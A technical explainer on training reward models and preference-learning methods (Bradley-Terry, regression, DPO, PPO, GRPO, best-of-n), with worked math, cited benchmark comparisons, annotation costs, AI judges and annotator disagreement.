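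At the same 18 bytes per parameter, training every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 144 gigabytes, too much for one processor. Low-rank adaptation reduces the memory needed by freezing the original weights and adding a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, training a rank-16 correction changes 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The frozen weights still take up memory, but they need no gradients or optimiser records. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) combines low-rank adaptation with full training of the new head, which has no pretrained weights to correct. It uses two passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

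Freezing the language model completely takes the least compute. *OR Else* (2026) describes a reward model built on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, compressed to four bits per weight. Its head has two layers and about a million trainable parameters. Training took three passes over 8,000 pairs, in batches of 8, at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. Because the language model never changes, a researcher could compute the 16,000 final hidden states once, store them in about 65 megabytes, and train new heads on a laptop. But the head can use only information that is already accessible in the hidden states. Even so, Pukdee and colleagues got at least 74% accuracy from a single layer trained this way.

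Stored hidden states also work with other kinds of classifier. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tests a method that trains a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, without pairing them, and uses its log-odds as the score. These classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two public datasets labeled by an existing reward model.

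### Centring and forum votes

Comparisons leave the zero point free, so a model's scores can settle anywhere. The scores of the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark. The simplest correction is to subtract a constant after training so that a reference set of responses averages zero. Another is to add a small penalty during training:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-}) + \lambda\,(r^{+}+r^{-})^2$$

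For a given gap between two scores, the penalty is smallest when the scores are equal and opposite. Centring keeps the scores in a convenient range, but it doesn't make them comparable across prompts, because two excellent responses to one prompt will average about zero, and so will two terrible responses to another.

Comparing responses to different prompts would help connect the scales. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons of responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. However, the labels came from a reward model, and a person may find it much harder to say whether an explanation of the sky is better than an answer about tax.

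Forum votes provide many ordinary comparisons. If two answers to the same question have different vote totals, the one with more votes becomes the chosen response. Liu and colleagues note that Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models partly on about 1.5 million public comparisons, a substantial portion of them from the Stack Exchange forums. The *WorldPM* project used up to 15 million pairs from forum votes. A reward model can learn from votes first and then from a smaller, more carefully built dataset. But 15 million pairs is 50 times as many as in the recipe above, so a small laboratory would need to start from a model that someone else has pretrained on votes.

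### Other designs

A Bradley–Terry head takes little compute to train and run, but it outputs a score without an explanation. Other designs produce different information and usually need more compute.

| Design | What is trained | What comes out | At small scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A head, with some or all of the language model | A predicted rating | About as cheap as Bradley–Terry, but needs rated responses |
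| Several attributes | The same, with one output per attribute | Ratings for qualities such as correctness and length | Cheap, but someone must choose how to weight them |
| Generative | The language model with its original output layer, or nothing | A written judgement or a yes-or-no answer | Easy to try by prompting, slow if judgements are long |
| Reasoning | The same, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning | Long reasoning followed by a verdict | Affordable to run, expensive to train in full |
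| Written rubric | Often nothing | A result for each criterion, combined into a score | Cheap to set up, with a cost that grows with each criterion |

### Ratings, and how to combine them with comparisons

A regression model has the same structure as a Bradley–Terry model, but it learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and an annotator's rating. Its scores therefore have the same meaning as the ratings. On the scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a researcher can keep every response that scores above 3. But ratings are coarse, and in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

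To compare regression and Bradley–Terry fairly, Wang and colleagues had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. Three to five people judged each pair and said whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better. Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed left 6,766 for training. Wang and colleagues then trained 70-billion-parameter models and tested them on the original RewardBench. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0, and ordinary Bradley–Terry scored 91.5.

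The ordinary loss ignores how strong each preference is. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to include the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-}-m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})$$

The margin version requires a larger gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled version has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the data. Suppose annotators find one response much better, and the model correctly scores it higher, but only by 1. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the wrong response higher by 3, the losses are 6.0 and 9.1. The scaled version therefore puts more weight on pairs the model ranks wrongly. It scored 92.7, about level with regression, while the margin version stayed at 91.5.

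The best method first trained a regression model on helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the comparisons with a scaled Bradley–Terry loss. This scored 93.7. Reversing the order gave only 92.2, perhaps because Bradley–Terry scores can start far outside the 0-to-4 range that regression has to match. Converting the old ratings into pairs for the second stage gave 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the gain seems to come from the new comparisons. Finally, extending the change in weights between the two stages by about 50% raised the score to 94.1.

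The exact ranking is uncertain because these differences are small and Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose among saved versions of each model. Liu and colleagues instead found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss beat every alternative they tried. But AI models labelled most of their pairs, which lacked the graded human preferences that make the scaled loss useful. A small laboratory can try the combined method on a smaller base model because the ratings and comparisons are public.

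Regression also extends easily to several attributes. One version in *HelpSteer2-Preference* predicts scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then adds them using chosen weights. This version scored 92.4, slightly less than predicting helpfulness alone, but the separate scores can show why a response scored badly. The weights could also vary with the reader, so a version for children might subtract points for complexity. ArmoRM, a model that Liu and colleagues used to select data, uses a small additional network to set the weights based on the context.

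### Models that write a judgement

A generative reward model keeps its original output layer and answers in words. In the simplest version, a researcher shows an existing language model two responses and asks which is better, without any further training. Wang and colleagues instead trained a model to write the explanations that annotators had given for their choices. That model scored 88.1, while a model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The explanations were few and loosely structured, so better ones might help more. Showing each pair in both orders during training helped, because it discouraged the model from favouring one position.

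A written judgement can take hundreds of tokens, while a scoring head takes about as much computation as generating one token. Verdicts on pairs are also awkward for training a policy, which requires a score for each response. Asking for a rating from 1 to 10 provides that score but produces many ties, as the *RewardBench 2* experiments found. Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question about one response and compute the score from the probabilities of the two answers. *RLBFF* (2025) uses this method. It trains its generative models for three passes over the data but limits its scoring-head models to one.

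Reasoning reward models make the written part much longer. RM-R1 starts from an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model and trains it in two stages. In the first, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes evaluations of nearly 9,000 pairs. About a quarter reach the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 receives each faulty evaluation with the correct answer and rewrites it. The Qwen model then learns to imitate the resulting set of evaluations.

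The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs, with the reward model itself as the policy. The model writes seven evaluations of each pair. Each evaluation gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, and training makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely. The model is prompted to classify the task first. If the task has a definite solution, as in mathematics, the model solves it before judging the responses. Otherwise, it writes its own weighted criteria. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight and preferred the more accurate response. A version trained without the first stage chose a tidy list that included symptoms not typical of the disease.

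To test whether the reasoning itself helps, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to give only the verdict. This verdict-only model averaged 77.4 across three benchmarks, compared with 81.2 for RM-R1. Adding the first stage of RM-R1's training raised its average only to 77.8, so learning from stronger models' evaluations doesn't explain most of the difference.

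The benefit is less clear for a small laboratory. The 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 73.9, below the 77.5 of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with an ordinary head. Chen and colleagues trained it on eight H100 processors, and each evaluation can run to 8,192 tokens. The first stage alone takes much less compute and averaged 79.2 at 32 billion parameters, so it is a reasonable place to start.

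### Scoring against a written rubric

RM-R1 writes new criteria for each question, but a researcher can instead write them in advance. For a child's question about the sky, a rubric might give 0.5 for being correct, 0.3 for explaining every technical term and 0.2 for saying why the blue light comes from all directions. The plain response would score 1.0 and the technical one 0.5. For a physics student, the researcher could change the rubric without collecting new comparisons or retraining anything.

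A researcher can use an existing language model to check each criterion or train one to do it. *RLBFF* trains a model to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle. Checking three criteria separately for 64 responses takes 192 calls to the model, which is manageable for an evaluation, but the number of calls grows quickly during reinforcement learning.

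## How does a preference signal change what a model does?

A reward model only scores text. Several methods use those scores to change the policy's behaviour, and the simplest does so without updating the policy's weights.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no training, so it is the quickest way to find out which responses an existing reward model scores highly. The drawback is the compute each request takes. With n = 16, the policy generates 16 explanations of why the sky is blue for every one that the user sees.

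Choosing the best of 16 changes how often each response reaches the user, and KL divergence measures the size of the change. It is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the log of the ratio between a response's new and old probability. To calculate it, rank all possible responses by reward and let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. That density is the ratio of new to old probability, and therefore

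$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.19 for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Doubling n doubles the compute but adds less than 0.7 to the divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that the policy never produces the same response twice. If a policy can give only two responses, each half the time, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which is usually true for paragraphs of text but not for one-word answers.

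Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n responses beats a single fresh response at most n/(n+1) of the time. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins 1/(n+1) of the time. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Training the policy moves the cost from each request to a single training run. The usual objective is

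$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref, the reference policy, is a frozen copy of the starting policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the penalty also preserves variety in the responses.

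This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Let Z(x) be its actual sum, and divide by it to define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

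The policy can't affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then normalised so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the starting policy gives the technical account of the sky 90% of the time and the plain one 10%, and the plain account's reward is higher by 2. With β = 1, the plain account's weight becomes 0.1 × e² = 0.74, compared with 0.9 for the technical account, so the plain account's probability rises to 45%. With β = 0.5, its weight becomes 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46, and its probability rises to 86%.

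When β = 1, the policy stops at 45% because that mixture has the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. With rewards of 2 and 0, staying at the start gives an average reward of 0.2 and no penalty. Always giving the plain account gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10 = 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The 45% mixture gives an average reward of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.41, for a total of 0.49.

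The result depends heavily on the starting policy. A response that the starting policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, and a one-in-a-million response needs a reward about 14β higher than that of a nearly certain response to become equally likely.

### What PPO and GRPO do

No program can compute Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error instead. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, repeats these steps:

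1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each response. The program subtracts β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's. On average, this subtraction equals the KL penalty.
3. A value model, a second network that learns alongside the policy, predicts the final reward from the text so far. The advantage is the amount by which the actual result exceeds the prediction.
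4. The program makes several small updates to the policy. They raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens with a negative one.
5. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes new responses.

The recorded responses become a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot, so PPO limits how far one batch can move it. For a token with advantage A, and a ratio ρ between its new and recorded probability, the program maximises

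$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising the token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 become advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The updates then work much as in PPO. If all the responses get the same score, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

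### DPO

Direct preference optimisation runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If each reward function determines a best policy, then a policy also determines a reward function for which it is the best. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

This still contains Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the remaining terms into the ordinary reward-model loss and replaced π* with the policy in training, π_θ:

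$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. In the sky example with β = 1, the probability of the plain account rose from 10% to 45%, so its implicit reward is log 4.5 ≈ 1.5. The probability of the technical account fell from 90% to 55%, so its implicit reward is log(55/90) ≈ −0.5. The gap between them is 2, which equals the reward advantage that produced this policy.

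At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss then pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, but both pushes act on the same weights and can interfere. As in reward-model training, the loss gives little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

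DPO needs less memory than PPO. The table below is based on 18 bytes per parameter for models in training and 2 for frozen ones, and excludes the memory needed to process the text.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory if each model has 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None | Policy, reward model | 4 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference policy, reward model | 40 GB |
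| GRPO | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 22 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 20 GB |

DPO also saves time, because the policy doesn't generate any responses during training. But its loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to responses that appear in no pair. PPO would sample and score some of those responses, whereas DPO trains only on the pairs. The two methods share an optimum in theory, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this holds only under an implicit assumption.

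Most variants of DPO change one part of the loss. IPO replaces the logistic loss with (Δ − 1/(2β))², where Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios. When annotators always choose the same response, DPO's loss keeps falling as Δ grows, which pushes the policy ever further from the reference. IPO's loss rises once Δ passes its target of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1.

KTO learns from judgements of single responses, such as a thumbs up or down, instead of comparisons between two responses. SimPO removes the reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, which corrects for length, and trains the model to make the chosen response's average higher by a set margin.

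### Does the implicit reward generalise?

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, since anyone with both the policy and its reference can compute the implicit reward of a new response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this implicit reward with an ordinary reward model that has its own scoring head. Both fitted the training data about equally well. In five tests on unfamiliar kinds of data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

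This is surprising, because the two can share the same base model, data and loss. One explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because raising the reward of a correct response requires making the policy more likely to write it, and writing a response can be harder than checking it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with a puzzle in which the task is to find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the same model couldn't produce a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities, so a correct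 route can become 100 times more likely and still be almost impossible to sample.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's reliance on particular words. Suppose training raises the probability of "air scatters the blue part". A paraphrase such as "blue light bounces around more" uses different tokens, so its implicit reward may not rise and can even fall. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which is often similar for two texts that mean the same thing. They tested this by training both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models did better on data similar to the training data and on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did equally well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

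DPO's lower accuracy as a reward model doesn't necessarily make its policy worse. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. The lower accuracy matters more when the implicit reward has to rank new responses, as in best-of-n sampling or in repeated rounds of DPO where the policy labels its own data. Lin and colleagues recommend a separate reward model for the repeated rounds.

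### Is DPO or PPO better?

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO outperformed PPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In the simpler task of writing positive film reviews, DPO got more reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it, and better tuning might have improved its results.

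Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more thorough comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the same 13-billion-parameter model each time, trained it by both methods on each of five datasets, and averaged the results over six categories of test. The model scored 56.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
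| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues describe DPO as the better method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but their scores show PPO ahead, 64.9 to 64.1.

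PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has collected preferences. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of a school mathematics test, PPO raised accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%. Smaller reward models were generally less useful on prompts unlike those in their training data, so a small laboratory may not see the same benefit.

In newer results on small models, no method is consistently best. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares up to six methods on models including SmolLM-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. On SmolLM, PPO averaged 4.94 and DPO 4.70, compared with 4.84 before training. On Llama, DPO scored higher than PPO, 6.45 to 6.23, compared with 6.33 before training. These differences are too small to establish a ranking. The only large change was on Llama, where the score fell to 2.12 with ORPO, a method that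 combines preference learning with supervised fine-tuning.

Methods can also be compared by how much reward each gains for a given KL divergence. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the maximum gain from the formula for π*. To estimate it, they sampled responses from the starting policy and averaged the rewards, weighting each response in proportion to e^{r/β}. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough, so a researcher can estimate the limit before training anything.

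In experiments with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, best-of-n sampling came close to the highest possible reward-model score at every level of KL divergence. PPO, GRPO and DPO all scored well below that limit, even after an extensive search for good settings. But best-of-n needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to reach the highest KL divergence, which is impractical for a deployed model. The experiments also measured reward-model scores, and pushing those too high can make responses worse.

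### Does the data matter more than the algorithm?

Many researchers say that the choice of preference data matters more than the choice of algorithm, and they usually cite Ivison and colleagues. Across the five datasets in that study, changing the data moved the average score by up to 6.3 points under either DPO or PPO, while changing the algorithm moved it by at most 1.2. Without Chatbot Arena, which lowered safety scores sharply, the range for DPO is still 4.3 points. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, written by Lambert, a co-author of the study, gives a similar breakdown. DPO on HH-RLHF added 1.3 points to the starting model, switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching to PPO added another 1.2.

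*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) overstates how much more data matters than the choice of algorithm. It compares an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. These figures aren't comparable, because the 8% is the gain over a model with no preference training, in the two categories that improved most, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics.

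The size of the data effect also depends on which tests are averaged. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data gave the lowest average and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, but the model's average on the other five categories rose slightly.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, held the data fixed and varied the algorithm in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using about 235 processor-hours in total. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of 19 DPO variants was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. An online method from the GRPO family, which learns from fresh responses, beat DPO by 8.9 points. At least on the task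 used for training, learning from fresh responses mattered much more than modifying DPO's loss. On a harder mathematics test, the five methods compared finished within 0.54 points of each other.

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from worst to best, scoring 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this reversal is due to answer format. Li's main measure accepts only answers in the expected form, and on a more lenient one, SimPO scores about 81% and supervised fine-tuning about 80%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most people, but Li's results make it a risky choice for models below 7 billion parameters.

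Studies also disagree about what makes preference data good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and the quality of the rejected ones much less. Ivison and colleagues conclude that good judgements matter more than good responses. Both could be right, since a careful annotator will choose better responses from the same pool.

Small differences between algorithms are hard to measure at any scale. Li found that a bug in the training code had made supposedly independent runs identical. In one set of five DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters, scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 in three runs after the bug was fixed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference, a researcher would need about 6 runs of each algorithm if the standard deviation is 0.6 points and about 80 if it is 2.3.

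## What do human comparisons contain, and what if annotators disagree?

Changing the preference data often alters a trained model more than changing the algorithm does. The model's behavior therefore depends on who makes the comparisons, which responses they see, and how the dataset records their disagreements.

### Collecting comparisons

Most projects ask annotators to compare responses, usually on a graded scale. On a five-point scale, an annotator comparing the two accounts of the sky can rate the plain one much better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or much worse. A scale with an even number of points rules out ties. But *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the RLHF textbook, notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training a reward model.

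If only the preferred option is recorded, "slightly better" counts as much as "much better", though it is a less reliable judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs judged "much better".

For conversations with several turns, some projects collect a preference only on the last response. Others collect one at every turn and continue from the chosen response, so a three-turn conversation gives three preference pairs, each with the earlier turns in its prompt. If the same person writes the prompts and judges the responses, that person may favor responses that flatter them. A second person could judge the responses instead, but the conversation would then have to wait for that person at every turn.

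Ideally, annotators compare responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. Researchers call these comparisons on-policy data. Each model has its own style of wording and layout, and a reward model may misjudge responses in a style missing from its training data. Because the model being trained keeps changing, developers collect comparisons in rounds, and Meta used 14 rounds for Llama 2.

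Many developers buy comparisons from specialist companies. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, according to Lambert. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then use the early batches to correct misunderstandings. The buyer often discards much of the data from those batches. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, but this doesn't always happen. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data is probably never used in a final model. Contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data.

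A small study can cost far less. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) paid 899 people $3.75 each to make 20 choices about films or moral dilemmas, or about $3,400 in total before any recruitment fees. Most language-model comparisons would cost more, because checking two long technical answers is harder than choosing a film. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using the choices of a chatbot's ordinary users, who may not be paying attention. Its method shows users responses from two different models, uses the known difference between the models to identify inattentive users, and discards their labels.

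### Can an AI judge replace the annotator?

Many teams avoid the expense of human comparisons by asking a language model to choose. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had three open models judge 2,500 pairs each, in both orders. Each model's 5,000 judgements took between 49 and 122 minutes on one workstation.

AI judgements match human ones only part of the time. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges compared corrections of grammatical errors, and four people judged 100 of the same pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time when the AI judges were unanimous, but 57.9% when they split two to one. Keeping only unanimous labels is therefore an easy way to improve the data, though it removes many of the closest comparisons.

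AI judges' verdicts also depend on details that should not matter. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdicts of Jha's judges on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's required answer format, its verdicts matched its earlier ones on 47% of 500 pairs. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people preferred responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose them 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The test had only 30 pairs, so the human figure is rough, but a 40-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

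How often an AI judge agrees with people also depends on which people are asked. In MultiPref, a public dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. All three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The two groups' labels still produced the same ranking of six chatbots, because the differences largely averaged out. Averaging helps a reward model less, since it learns from each pair separately.

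### What the choices encode

A reward model can predict people's choices without revealing the reasons for them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that describes those reasons in plain language.

1. Find how the responses differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences. On average, four are active for any pair.
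2. Name each feature. A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes the difference in a phrase such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the feature stays only if the model's answers correlate with its values.
3. Relate the features to people's choices. For a feature with value z and a difference in length ℓ, a logistic regression estimates

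$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. The first two steps don't use the choices, so a researcher can check what a set of responses could reveal before paying anyone to compare them.

Together, the features achieved about two thirds of a 3-billion-parameter reward model's improvement over guessing, so they retain much of the predictable information. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the annotator's written explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

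Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the strongest patterns in four of those datasets. Changes in a response's win rate are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Higher win rate | Lower win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
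| HH-RLHF, early data from Anthropic | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM, conversations about contested topics | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion (−14) |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

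Preferences often conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Arena and Reddit but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters tend to vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer the model to turn down harmful requests. Developers often combine such datasets, which can train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

These patterns are correlations, and the obvious interpretation can be wrong. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves at the political centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result for sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it.

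In many of the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response declined a harmful request and the other complied, and voters usually chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. It got 46.2% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original data, with no measurable loss on the other questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the original data had taught the model to prefer unsafe responses.

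Swapping the labels also overrules the voters. That is easy to defend when a request is dangerous, but a developer could use the same method to remove any preference they dislike.

### How often do annotators disagree?

Published datasets usually contain one label per pair, even when several people judged it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual judgements for two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and each annotator's preference is the difference between their two ratings.

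They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O is how often two annotators give labels i and j to the same pair, and E is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements count more than small ones.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
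| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where each response is someone's strong preference | 11% | 15% |

A pair counts as diverging when annotators prefer different responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference.

Three of the researchers then looked for causes in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation to 20% and 22%, and errors in a response to 14% and 24%. Some disagreements were about technical depth, as with the two accounts of the sky. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than careless annotation, although the three researchers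 agreed only moderately about the causes.

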